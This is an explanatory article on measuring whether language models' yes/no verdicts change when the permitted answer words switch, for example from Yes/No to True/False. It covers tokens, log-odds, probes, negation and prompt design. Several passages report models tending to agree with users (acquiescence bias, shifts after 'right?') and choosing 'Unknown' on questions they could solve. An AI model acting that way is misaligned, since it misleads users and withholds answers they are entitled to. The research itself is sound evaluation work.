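# Yes/No or True/False: Testing Whether a Language Model's Answers Depend on the Label Words

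## How a language model answers a yes/no question

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People often ask these models yes/no questions and tell them which words to answer with. Suppose a model outputs Yes when asked "Is Kilimanjaro taller than Mont Blanc? Answer Yes or No", but outputs False when asked "Is Kilimanjaro taller than Mont Blanc? Answer True or False". Kilimanjaro is about a thousand metres taller, so False is wrong, but even someone who didn't know the heights could tell that one of the answers must be wrong because they contradict each other.

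This exchange is invented, but researchers have measured the same kind of change. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, replaced "True or False" with "Yes or No" in prompts about school maths problems and changed nothing else. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered correctly much less often with "Yes or No", at least when the prompt did not tell it to solve the problem first.

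Comparing a model's answers under different answer words tests whether they depend only on what the question asks or also on the words available for answering it. The *label set* is the pair of answer words a prompt allows, such as Yes/No or True/False. The *affirmative answer* is the word that accepts the proposition, such as Yes, True, Correct or 1. The *verdict* is the model's output translated back into "accepts" or "rejects", so Yes and True express the same verdict. A *flip* is a question on which the verdict differs between two label sets. The *judgment* is whatever inside the network carries information about whether the proposition holds. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between judgment and verdict in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. A flip shows that the verdict changed, but it is harder to tell whether the judgment changed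 too.

### From the prompt to the answer word

Before the model receives a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into *tokens*, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, whole words and punctuation marks. A common word is usually one token, while other words are usually split into several. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) gives an example in which "terrible" becomes "terri" and "ble". Capital letters and spaces also affect the tokens, so "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front can be three different tokens.

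The model then computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, its probability is

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1, so Yes and No share the total with every other way the text could go on. The software running the model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process, which is how longer answers arise.

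Here is how the Kilimanjaro question could come out, with invented numbers and the most probable token winning:

| Label set | Affirmative answer | Negative answer | All other tokens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | Yes 0.45 | No 0.40 | 0.15 | accepts |
| True/False | True 0.30 | False 0.50 | 0.20 | rejects |

The verdicts are opposites, but the probabilities behind them are not that far apart. They can be compared using the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other. For Yes against No it is ln(0.45/0.40), about 0.12, and for True against False it is ln(0.30/0.50), about −0.51. The verdict depends only on the sign of the log-odds. Changing the label set lowered the log-odds by 0.63, which reversed the verdict because the log-odds started close to zero. A question with log-odds of 3 under Yes/No could move just as far and keep its verdict.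 A flip may therefore reflect a modest shift on a question where the model was nearly undecided, and readers can't tell from the number of flips alone how big the shifts were.

When answers are drawn at random, some will appear to flip even if the label words stay the same. For example, if Yes has a probability of 0.45 and No has 0.40, two runs of the same Yes/No prompt would disagree about half the time, counting only runs that produce one of the two words.

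Real measurements have to deal with the spellings as well. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, first adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that can begin a "yes", in either case and with or without a leading space, and then does the same for "no". If the two totals are $P_Y$ and $P_N$, the log-odds of Yes over No are

$$\ln\frac{P_Y}{P_N}$$ The sums matter because several spellings of one answer compete for the same probability.

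Comparing label words this way always yields an answer, even when that answer is meaningless. If True has a probability of 0.003 and False 0.002, the result is "accepts", although the model would almost certainly have written something else. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that label words often get extremely small probabilities when a prompt neither explains the task nor lists the permitted answers. They tried ten wordings of such bare prompts and ten of prompts with clear instructions on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the bare prompts and by 2 to 3% on average across the prompts with clear instructions. Comparing Yes/No with True/False on bare prompts would therefore pick up a lot of noise that has little to do with the label words.

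The alternative is to let the model write and then search its text for an answer word. This captures what a user would see, but the text may contain both words or neither, in which case Pecher and colleagues assign no answer. The answer word's position also matters because each token can draw only on what comes before it, so an answer given in the first word cannot benefit from the working that follows. Song and colleagues noticed that their models tended to choose True or False before solving the problem, and added a second version of the prompt with an instruction to solve it first.

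### Judging, mapping and producing

To answer a yes/no question correctly, a language model has to judge whether the proposition is true, map that judgment to one of the permitted words, and produce that word. A changed answer can come from any of these three steps.

The division between judging and mapping is easiest to see in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is an arbitrary letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes the task as predicting the right answer phrase and then mapping it to its letter, a skill called symbol binding. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) presents evidence that models settle on an option before the prompt calls for a response and attach the letter closer to output. A model answering Yes or No also has to do this mapping, though it is easy to overlook because the words already have a meaning.

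In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found failures at each step. They gave small open models 1,200 logical conclusions to check. Half followed from their premises, and each of the others had a single edit that made it invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

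This model scored YES above NO on all 1,200 items, whether or not the conclusion was valid. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input, and tested it on logical structures absent from its training. It separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case, here a valid conclusion, scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's own YES and NO scores also tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. The model failed at producing the answer because of an extreme *response bias*, a pull towards one answer regardless of content. Shifting the cut-off between YES and NO by one fitted amount raised accuracy to 81%, which would have been impossible if the model had made no useful judgment.

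The same model also answered YES every time when asked to check the stated final position of an ant moving across a grid. On paths of four to six moves, the difference between YES and NO scores had an AUROC of 0.54, and the probe reached only 0.58. There was hardly any judgment to recover on these paths, unlike in the logic task, even though the model's outputs on the two tasks were identical.

Mapping failed in a different way when Villuri and colleagues made "B" stand for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one. With one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reached an AUROC of 0.03, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. To be wrong so consistently, the model must have separated the supported conclusions from the unsupported ones very well but attached them to the wrong letters. The 8-billion-parameter version had a more mundane production failure,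 in which 113 of its 1,200 free-form replies contained neither YES nor NO.

Jang and colleagues tested whether a new label set changes a model's judgment by keeping the input fixed and changing only the instruction, mainly with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted a linear predictor to the model's internal states just before a Yes/No answer, to tell whether the model had been shown a correct or an incorrect answer to a question. When the model had to reply with letters or a sentence instead, the same predictor's AUROC was on average within 0.009 of that of predictors fitted to those formats.

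When the labels were reversed, so that "No" meant correct and "Yes" meant incorrect, the model's verdicts reached an AUROC of only 0.617 and the predictor's fell to 0.640. Jang and colleagues then identified the directions in the network's internal state that vary with the instruction and removed them from the predictor, whose AUROC recovered to 0.781. Much of the lost information was therefore still present in the internal state, even though the verdicts had become unreliable.

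A judgment may be readable from the network even if the model doesn't use it, so Jang and colleagues tested whether it affects the answer by pushing the internal state along the predictor's direction and watching the output. Each unit of push moved the score gap between the answers meaning "correct" and "incorrect" by 2.39 under Yes/No, but by only 0.46 when "B" meant correct and "A" meant incorrect. So the judgment does affect the answer, but much more weakly with some label sets than with others. That difference alone could flip the answer to a close question even if the judgment stayed the same.

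These are small models by current standards. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, tested more recent ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, and collected 1.1 million replies to questions about moral stories in six languages. They read many replies twice, once by the opening yes or no and once by the whole sentence. The two readings disagreed in 3.3% of replies after a plain question such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% after "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The full sentences still expressed much the same judgments, but the rule for turning the opening word into a verdict failed because speakers and languages differ on what "yes" means after a negative question. The researcher's method of turning words into verdicts can therefore also produce a flip.

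*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that one token in a yes/no answer carries three things: the verdict, the word "yes" or "no", and the position of the chosen option in the prompt. A model that outputs Yes may accept the proposition, favour the word, or favour the option listed first. A single answer is not enough to tell which.

### Where the problem came from

The choice of label words was already a problem between about 2020 and 2022, before today's chatbots, when researchers often classified texts by turning each one into a sentence with a gap and letting a language model fill it. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) called the rule that assigns a word to each class a *verbalizer*. To test whether two sentences contradict each other, they could write "Mia likes pie? ___,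 Mia hates pie." and compare how likely the model was to fill the gap with Yes or No. For one dataset they used both No/Yes/Maybe and Wrong/Right/Maybe. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze applied both yes/no and true/false to the same set of yes/no questions and combined the resulting models, because they had too little data to tell which wording worked best.

The choice of label words affected accuracy in early experiments. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, trained a model on 16 examples per class to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It scored 92.7% with great/terrible, 91.5% with cat/dog and 83.2% with terrible/great. Unrelated words therefore lowered accuracy less than reversed ones, which bears on the later debate over whether models follow the meaning of prompts. In *Automatically Identifying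 Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020) reported an average of 57.2% over four tasks with random words and 69.1% with hand-picked ones. These figures are mainly of historical interest because they come from small models retrained for each task, whereas a current chatbot is just given an instruction. By 2022 Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, were asking models questions like "Are mountains tall?" without retraining them, and found the answers to single prompts very noisy. They pooled seven pairs of words, from Yes/No and True/False to Pass/Fail and On/Off, along with several phrasings of the question, and took whichever answer the model rated most likely. Pooling made the answers more consistent, but it also hid any disagreement between Yes/No and True/False.

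## Writing prompts that ask the same thing

Sahu and colleagues pooled seven pairs of answer words, which makes sense only if the pairs are interchangeable. For some questions they aren't. If the question is "Was it wrong to break the promise?" and the permitted answers are Right and Wrong, the output Wrong could mean that breaking the promise was wrong, which accepts the proposition, or that the proposition is false, which rejects it. On and Off are ambiguous in the same way as answers to "Is the heating off?" Yes/No and True/False are seldom this ambiguous, but switching between them can still change what the model has to do.

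Two prompts ask the same thing if they contain the same proposition and matching answers are correct under the same facts, so that Yes is right exactly when True is right. They must also allow the same other answers, such as "unknown", and call for the same kind of assessment. The last condition is easy to break. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared five ways of asking whether a model agrees with a statement, and banned "true", "accurate" and "acceptable" from all five because those words could turn a question about agreement into one about fact or approval.

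Even with that precaution, answers differed 7.00% of the time between two wordings and 4.17% of the time between two identical calls, so more than half of the disagreement would have appeared without any rewording. The study covered only eight models, and an analysis that accounted for this could not rule out chance as the cause of the rest. Careful matching can evidently reduce wording effects to nearly the level of random change.

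### Crossing the sentence with the answer words

People answer questions with yes or no and call statements true or false, so the most natural prompts for the two label pairs also differ in wording: "Is Kilimanjaro taller than Mont Blanc?" for yes/no and "Kilimanjaro is taller than Mont Blanc" for true/false. If the model's answer changes between them, a researcher can't tell whether the labels or the wording caused the change.

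Yes and no are also more flexible than true and false. Roelofsen and Farkas (2015), in *Polarity particle responses as a window onto the interpretation of questions*, point out that yes and no can respond to statements as well as questions: "Yes, she did" works after both "Amy left" and "Did Amy leave?" But "True" is an odd reply to the question. "No, she didn't" contradicts someone who has just stated that Amy left, but not someone who merely asked. Farkas and Bruce (2009), in *On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions*, describe the possible reactions to statements and to yes/no questions as overlapping only in part. A language model that tends to go along with its user might therefore give more affirmative answers to statements than to questions, whichever label words it uses.

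The remedy is to write every combination of sentence form and label set:

| | Yes/No | True/False |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is Kilimanjaro taller than Mont Blanc? Answer Yes or No. | Is Kilimanjaro taller than Mont Blanc? Answer True or False. |
| Statement | Kilimanjaro is taller than Mont Blanc. Answer Yes or No. | Kilimanjaro is taller than Mont Blanc. Answer True or False. |

Comparing prompts within a row shows the effect of the answer words, because the sentence stays the same, and comparing them within a column shows the effect of the sentence. The tempting diagonal comparison, between the question with Yes/No and the statement with True/False, mixes the two effects.

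Comparing only the diagonal can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model accepts 62% of the propositions as questions with Yes/No, 55% as questions with True/False, 58% as statements with Yes/No, and 60% as statements with True/False. The diagonal includes only the 62% and the 60%, so the label set seems to make little difference. But changing the labels from Yes/No to True/False lowers acceptance by 7 points for questions and raises it by 2 for statements. Acceptance is lower in both of the awkward pairings, so the likely cause is the poor fit between sentence and labels rather than the words True and False themselves. The comparison by Song and colleagues has only one row, so it could not have revealed this pattern.

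The statement prompts are a little abrupt, so a researcher may want to add a line explaining the task that suits all four prompts, such as "Respond to the following." "Is this true or false?" wouldn't work, because yes or no can't answer a question that offers two alternatives, like Roelofsen and Farkas's example "Is the door open or is it closed?" Huang and colleagues asked their models questions of this type ("wrong or right?") and treated answers that began with yes or no as unreadable.

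### Negated questions

A single "not" causes more trouble than anything else in the wording, because it can make "No" ambiguous. If someone answers "No" to "Isn't Paris in Spain?", they probably mean "No, it isn't", which rejects the proposition that Paris is in Spain. But they could also mean "No, it is", which disagrees with the negation and accepts the proposition.

Farkas and Roelofsen explain this in a later version of their account by separating two things that a response word can express. One is whether the answer's own sentence is positive or negative. The other is whether that sentence agrees with what the other speaker put forward or reverses it. English "yes" can express either a positive sentence or agreement, and "no" either a negative sentence or a reversal. After "Is Paris in Spain?" this is harmless, since "it is" is both positive and in agreement. After "Is Paris not in Spain?"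 the two come apart:

| Full answer | Its own sentence | Relation to "Paris is not in Spain" | Fitting response words |
|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't. | negative, so "no" | agrees, so "yes" | both |
| It is. | positive, so "yes" | reverses, so "no" | both |

People find such answers hard to interpret too. In an experiment by Kramer and Rawlins, which Roelofsen and Farkas review, participants read short scenes ending in a one-word answer. In one, John has not gone on vacation, Sue asks "Did John not take his vacation?" and Bill, who knows the facts, replies "Yes." Participants rated how natural the reply was from 1 to 7 and judged whether it was true. They found one-word answers to negative questions less natural than truthful one-word answers to positive questions, and disagreed more about what the answers to negative questions meant. They took both "yes" and "no" more often to confirm the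 negative statement than to reject it. Some linguists nevertheless hold that each one-word answer has a single meaning.

Other languages assign their answer words differently. French uses *oui* to agree with a positive sentence and *si* to contradict a negative one. German also has a word for contradicting a negative, *doch*, which the linguist Manfred Krifka and colleagues have studied experimentally. The Japanese *hai*, usually translated as "yes", confirms the negative in answer to a neutral negative question.

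Language models don't follow one rule for answering negative questions either. Huang and colleagues compared the yes or no that opened each answer with the rest of the sentence, and counted how often "yes" went with the term named in the question or "no" with its opposite. In English the share was 0.97 for questions beginning "Wasn't" and 0.99 for "Don't you think". It was only 0.22 for questions such as "Do you not agree with what X did?", where "yes" usually meant "I do not agree". Individual models ranged from 0.01 to 0.50 on these questions. For negated adjectives, as in "Wasn't it wrong?", the average was 0.91 in French and 0.21 in Chinese. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from the same company, favoured opposite conventions when answering the Japanese for "Do you not oppose?" So a researcher can't fix the scoring by choosing one rule for each language.

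True and False avoid this problem, but only with statements. "False" applied to "Paris is not in Spain" literally means that Paris is in Spain. If the prompt is "Isn't Paris in Spain? Answer True or False", it is unclear whether True applies to the positive or the negative version. With Yes/No, a negated statement is as ambiguous as a negated question. So among the negated versions of the four prompts in the two-by-two design, only the statement with True/False labels has a clear answer. If a model's answer flips between that prompt and any of the others, the flip may reflect only an answering convention.

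A model may not follow a question's literal meaning even when that meaning is clear. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models of up to 70 billion parameters cases from law, medicine and finance. They asked about each case in plain form ("Is this a courts question?") and negated form ("This is not a courts question, correct?"), which reverses the right answer. Each case had at least 54 yes/no versions, some with an added premise. The models answered 52 to 61% of the individual questions correctly, and no model got every version of any case right. Requiring every version to be right is a very strict standard. The scoring also counts "Yes" as confirming the negated statement, which is sensible after "correct?", but some of the supposed errors may reflect a different way of using "yes".

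The main comparison is therefore better without negated items. If negation is of interest, these items need a separate group and answers that spell out the proposition. Huang and colleagues had models choose between letters attached to full sentences, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". With this format, the median correlation between the stories' scores under plain and negated questions was 0.95, compared with 0.73 when the researchers scored the opening yes or no by a fixed rule.

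### Leading, evaluative and vague questions

Even without a "not", a small addition at the end of a sentence can change a model's answer. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared the endings "right?" and "maybe?" in 106 models. In the study's main wording, models agreed 27.3 points more often on average after "maybe?" than after "right?", and 103 of them differed in that direction. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often after "right?" and 14 points more often after "maybe?" Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that expressions seeking agreement made many models more likely to answer Yes. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the model, so adjusting for it afterwards would be difficult. Changing "Is X so?" to "X is so, right?" to make it more like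 a statement therefore adds a new influence on the answer.

Evaluative questions raise a different difficulty, because people disagree about whether moral or aesthetic claims can be true or false. A person might answer "Yes" to "Was what Finn did wrong?" as an opinion and still hesitate to call "What Finn did was wrong" true. Changing the label set may therefore change the question from what the model thinks to what the facts are, so a flip does not show that one of the answers is wrong. The evaluative words matter as well. When Huang and colleagues switched between pairs such as wrong/right and oppose/support, keeping the model and language the same, the scores for the stories had a median correlation of 0.82. Switching to another model while keeping the words gave 0.72, so changing the words made nearly as much difference as changing the model. An evaluative question must keep exactly the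 same terms under every label set.

The same goes for vague questions. Whether a tomato is a vegetable depends on where one draws the line, and someone may answer "not really, no" but be unwilling to call the statement false. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of words, which can matter when judges interpret a legal text. It compared nine versions of each question and found every model inconsistent across them. For Llama-70B, negating a question about agreement shifted the share of definite "covered" judgments by 44 points, and by 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions. These shifts did not come from swapping label words alone, but they show how far answers can move on borderline cases.

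Some questions contain a false assumption, such as "Did Einstein's second Nobel Prize come before 1930?" Einstein won only one. "No" could mean that the second prize didn't come before 1930, or that there was no second prize. The True/False version is also unclear, because a statement like this is false on Bertrand Russell's view but neither true nor false on P. F. Strawson's. The easiest solution is to test the assumption separately ("Einstein won two Nobel Prizes"), where No and False clearly mean the same thing. Items that keep the assumption belong in a separate group, along with the vague and evaluative ones, so that their flips don't inflate the figure for plain factual questions.

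### How much a change alters the task

Changes of answer format differ a lot in how much they alter the task, though researchers sometimes treat them all as the same kind of test. The following table lists them from the smallest alteration to the largest.

| Change | Example | What changes besides the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym words | Is Kilimanjaro taller than Mont Blanc? Answer True or False. | Nothing in the proposition or the usual meaning of the answers |
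| Neutral symbols | Is Kilimanjaro taller than Mont Blanc? Answer A for yes or B for no. | The model must take the label mapping from the prompt |
| Reversed mapping | Is Kilimanjaro taller than Mont Blanc? Answer No if it is and Yes if it isn't. | The label mapping contradicts the words' usual meaning |
| Negated question | Is Kilimanjaro not taller than Mont Blanc? Answer Yes or No. | The proposition, and perhaps what Yes and No mean |

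Only the synonyms test wording alone. With A and B, a flip may mean that the model matched the letters to the wrong answers. The digits 1 and 0 fall between synonyms and letters, since programmers conventionally use them for true and false, but a prompt should still define them. A reversed mapping also tests whether the model can suppress a strong habit, and Jang and colleagues found that their models' verdicts became unreliable when the mapping was reversed. The early film-review experiment by Gao, Fisch and Chen fits this order, since unrelated words reduced accuracy less than reversed ones.

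The order doesn't predict the size of the effect in every case. In Huang and colleagues' results, letters attached to full sentences gave steadier scores after a negated question than yes and no did, although letters are further from ordinary speech. The order does show how many explanations a flip leaves open, so each change needs its own comparison. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) tested three changes separately: replacing Yes/No with True/False, reversing the order of the options, and negation. Daniel Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise separated several phrasings: a choice between neutral options, a plain yes/no question, "do you agree", "don't you agree" (which the paper calls ambiguous), and a version about disagreement, where "No" means that the model agrees.

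"Synonym substitution" can mean replacing words in the question or replacing the answer words, but the two test different things. Takayama and colleagues tested yes/no questions with synonyms and with antonyms, and found models particularly vulnerable to antonyms. Replacing "taller" with "shorter" in the Kilimanjaro question reverses the correct answer, as adding "not" does, so the question tests a new proposition. However, "No" is a clear answer to "Is Kilimanjaro shorter than Mont Blanc?", while it can be ambiguous after a negated question. An antonym is therefore easier to score than a negation when a test needs a reversed question, but a test of the answer words should use neither.

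### Choosing the propositions

A good set has equal numbers of true and false propositions. Otherwise a response bias can look like accuracy. The small Qwen3 model that answered YES to all of Villuri and colleagues' logic questions would have scored 80% if four fifths of the conclusions had been valid. The false propositions shouldn't be false because of a "not", or the set won't separate the effect of falsity from the effect of negation. "Mont Blanc is taller than Kilimanjaro" is a better false item than "Kilimanjaro is not taller than Mont Blanc".

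The questions should also vary in difficulty. A strong model will rarely flip on very easy questions, because its log-odds are far from zero, so a set containing only easy questions would suggest that the answer words don't matter. If every question is much too hard, the model may be close to undecided on all of them and flip at the slightest change. Researchers should sort the questions into difficulty groups before they see any answers, so that the results can't influence the grouping. Huang and colleagues, for example, divided their 105 stories beforehand into 26 acceptable cases, 46 contested cases and 33 clear violations.

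Each label set also needs to be shown in both orders, as "Yes or No" and "No or Yes", and as "True or False" and "False or True". Braun kept the order constant across most phrasings, but a fixed order can still influence the answers. If a model favours the first option more strongly in "True or False" than in "Yes or No", that difference will look like an effect of the words when the order is fixed. Two sentence forms, two label sets and two orders make eight prompts per proposition, or 1,600 prompts for 200 propositions before any repeat runs.

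The remaining choice is whether to offer "unknown" as a third answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic problems, half true and half false, with and without this option. "Unknown" was never the correct answer. Adding it lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The effect was strongest for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder of the two problem collections, where accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

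Models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown" when either word replaced it, so the word itself hardly mattered. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Replacing True, False and Unknown with letters made little difference in most cases, and moving "Unknown" to another position changed its share of answers by at most 4.1 points.

Ling and colleagues conclude that much of this abstention does not reflect real uncertainty. When they removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions on which models had chosen it, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so if the models solved some of the questions and guessed the rest, they solved only about a third. A separate check of the written reasoning found a similar share, with the reasoning reaching the correct answer in 40.6% of the cases where a model chose "Unknown".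 So the option makes models withhold answers they could give, but they also choose it on many questions where they really are unsure.

A comparison of label sets must therefore offer "unknown" with every set or with none, using the same word in the same position. Offering it only with True/False, perhaps because logic exercises often do, could produce a difference of many points that has nothing to do with the words True and False. Even identical treatment may not remove the problem entirely, since models might choose "unknown" more often with one pair than with the other, and Ling and colleagues did not test Yes/No. The researcher should therefore run the main comparison without "unknown" and add a second one with it. The second comparison should count changes from Yes to "unknown" separately, because the model has withdrawn its answer rather than reversed it.

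## Running the test and recording the answers

### A new conversation for every prompt

Each of the eight prompts for a proposition needs its own conversation, because everything earlier in a conversation, including the model's replies, is part of the input for the next reply. If the True/False version follows the Yes/No version in the same conversation, the second answer may depend on the first.

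Armstrong measured how much one answer affects the next in 22 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The test used six questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Pairing the questions about each subject in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. Armstrong did not let the model answer the first question but inserted Yes or No as its reply, and then measured the log-odds of Yes on the second question. The effect of the first answer is the difference

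$$\kappa = \ell_{\text{after Yes}} - \ell_{\text{after No}}$$

where each $\ell$ is the log-odds after the inserted answer. The two conversations differ by one token, so nothing else can explain the difference.

Swapping the inserted answer changed the probability of Yes on the second question by an average of 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in Qwen3-0.6B. The direction of the change was much less consistent. The share of pairs in which the second answer moved the same way as the first ranged from 12% to 100%, and it was below half in 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions. Some movement in the opposite direction is reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But in one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the opening instructions described the model as a helpful assistant instead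 of a survey respondent.

Armstrong also ran six of the models with statements and True/False. The share hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B, but it fell from 56% to 35% in Gemma-2-9B. A shared conversation can therefore disturb the two label sets differently, and no simple correction would remove this afterwards. The pairs always contained two different questions, so they don't test what happens when a model gets the same proposition twice. The model might repeat its first verdict, which would hide a flip.

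Each new conversation also needs to start with the same instructions and no memory carried over from earlier chats. Mixing the label sets throughout the session helps, rather than running all the Yes/No prompts on Monday and all the True/False prompts on Friday, because a provider may change the model behind a product's name in between.

### Repeating identical prompts

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Many services have a *temperature* setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At 0, it should always pick the most probable token, but answers can still vary, for example because a provider's computers group requests differently and round the results slightly differently. Without a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt, a researcher would count these changes as effects of the label words.

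In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied how models describe ethnic communities that live on both sides of a border. They put 99 yes/no questions to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in English and Chinese, and ran each of the 396 combinations three times at temperature 0. All three answers agreed in 331 cases (83.6%). GPT-5.1 was stable on 97 of the 99 questions in English, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was stable on only 71 in Chinese.

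These figures cover three runs, so they need to be converted to a flip rate between two. If three yes/no answers aren't unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so the average disagreement between two runs is two thirds of the unstable share. That gives about 11% overall, 1% for GPT-5.1 in English and 19% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese. The estimates are rough because Sun and colleagues also counted a question as unstable if the model gave an unclear answer. Still, a flip rate of 10% between Yes/No and True/False would be far above GPT-5.1's baseline in English but below DeepSeek-V3.2's in Chinese.

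The researchers then reversed the printed order from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". Of the 331 stable questions, 328 kept their answer. Two of the other three changed from Yes to No and one from No to Yes, so there was no sign that the new order consistently favored either answer. Using only stable questions keeps random changes out of the comparison, but it also excludes the questions on which the model was closest to undecided, where the printed order would matter most. The 99.1% agreement is therefore good evidence that order rarely changes a stable answer, but it is little evidence about the other 65 questions.

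Keeping every question and running each version the same number of times is a better way to compare label sets. Three runs of the eight prompts for each of 200 propositions take 4,800 calls. Repeating only the Yes/No prompts isn't enough, because the model's answers may be steadier with one label set than with the other. More runs are necessary if the service doesn't allow temperature 0.

### Reading probabilities

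A researcher can get the answer from the probabilities of the label words or from the text the model writes. To use probabilities, the researcher adds up the probabilities of the tokens that can begin each answer and takes the log-odds, as Armstrong does.

Leaving out a spelling can reverse the result. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", take probability from each other. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.14, "No" 0.36 and "no" 0.02. Using only the capitalised words gives log-odds of ln(0.30/0.36), about −0.18, which counts as rejecting the proposition. Including both spellings gives ln(0.44/0.38), about 0.15, which counts as accepting it.

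At temperature 0, this model would still write "No", because that is the most probable single token. The sums describe which answer would be more common over many random draws, and that can differ from the answer given by the top token. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examines this problem in a yes/no test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture. It proves that if one of the lists includes the model's top token, comparing the highest-scoring token in each list gives the same answer as reading the top token, except when there is a tie. If neither list includes it, the comparison is between two tokens that the model didn't write, and either could score higher.

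Synonyms cause the same difficulty as spellings. "Correct" and "Right" may take probability from "True" without taking any from "Yes", which could make the label sets look different. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a check for this. Such competition cannot have changed the answer if the total probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the example above, 0.18 lies outside the lists and the gap is 0.06, so competition could matter. If Yes had 0.80 and No had 0.10, the remaining 0.10 would be smaller than the gap of 0.70, so competition could not have changed the answer.

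*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) scores True/False verdicts by averaging the logits of the tokens for each answer instead of summing their probabilities. Averaging gives a rare spelling as much weight as a common one, so adding a very unlikely spelling of "True" to the list would lower the score for "True" considerably but barely change the summed probability. Log-odds from the two methods aren't comparable.

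*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two ways of scoring multiple-choice answers, with the space before the letter either inside the letter's token or separate from it. That choice alone changed the top model in a small ranking from Llama 3.1 70B to Qwen 2.5 72B. The prompts for both label sets should therefore end the same way, and the lists should cover the same kinds of spelling. The first token must also identify the answer. If a tokenizer splits "Incorrect" into "In" and "correct", the score for "In" includes every other reply that starts with those letters.

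Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, left GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of its probability comparison for this reason. Other services return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, so one of the answers may have no probability listed, as *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes.

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, describe a way round this for services that let users add a constant to a token's logit. Let $S$ be the probability of Yes when only Yes and No count. It is at least $t$ exactly when the logit of Yes exceeds that of No by $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$ or more. Adding

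$$b = -\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

to the logit of Yes therefore makes the model output Yes only if $S$ is at least $t$. For a threshold of 0.8, $b$ is −1.39, and a model that still answers Yes with this handicap gives Yes at least four times the probability of No. The method requires the software to take the top token and the model to answer with one of the two words. One call per question shows on which side of the threshold the answer lies, and further calls can narrow the value down.

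### Comparing probabilities with the written answer

The answer with the highest first-token probability may differ from the answer the model writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two in six chat models. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the two answers differed in 9.0% of cases for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2. On survey questions about public issues, the figure reached 66.2%, partly because the model's written response was often a refusal.

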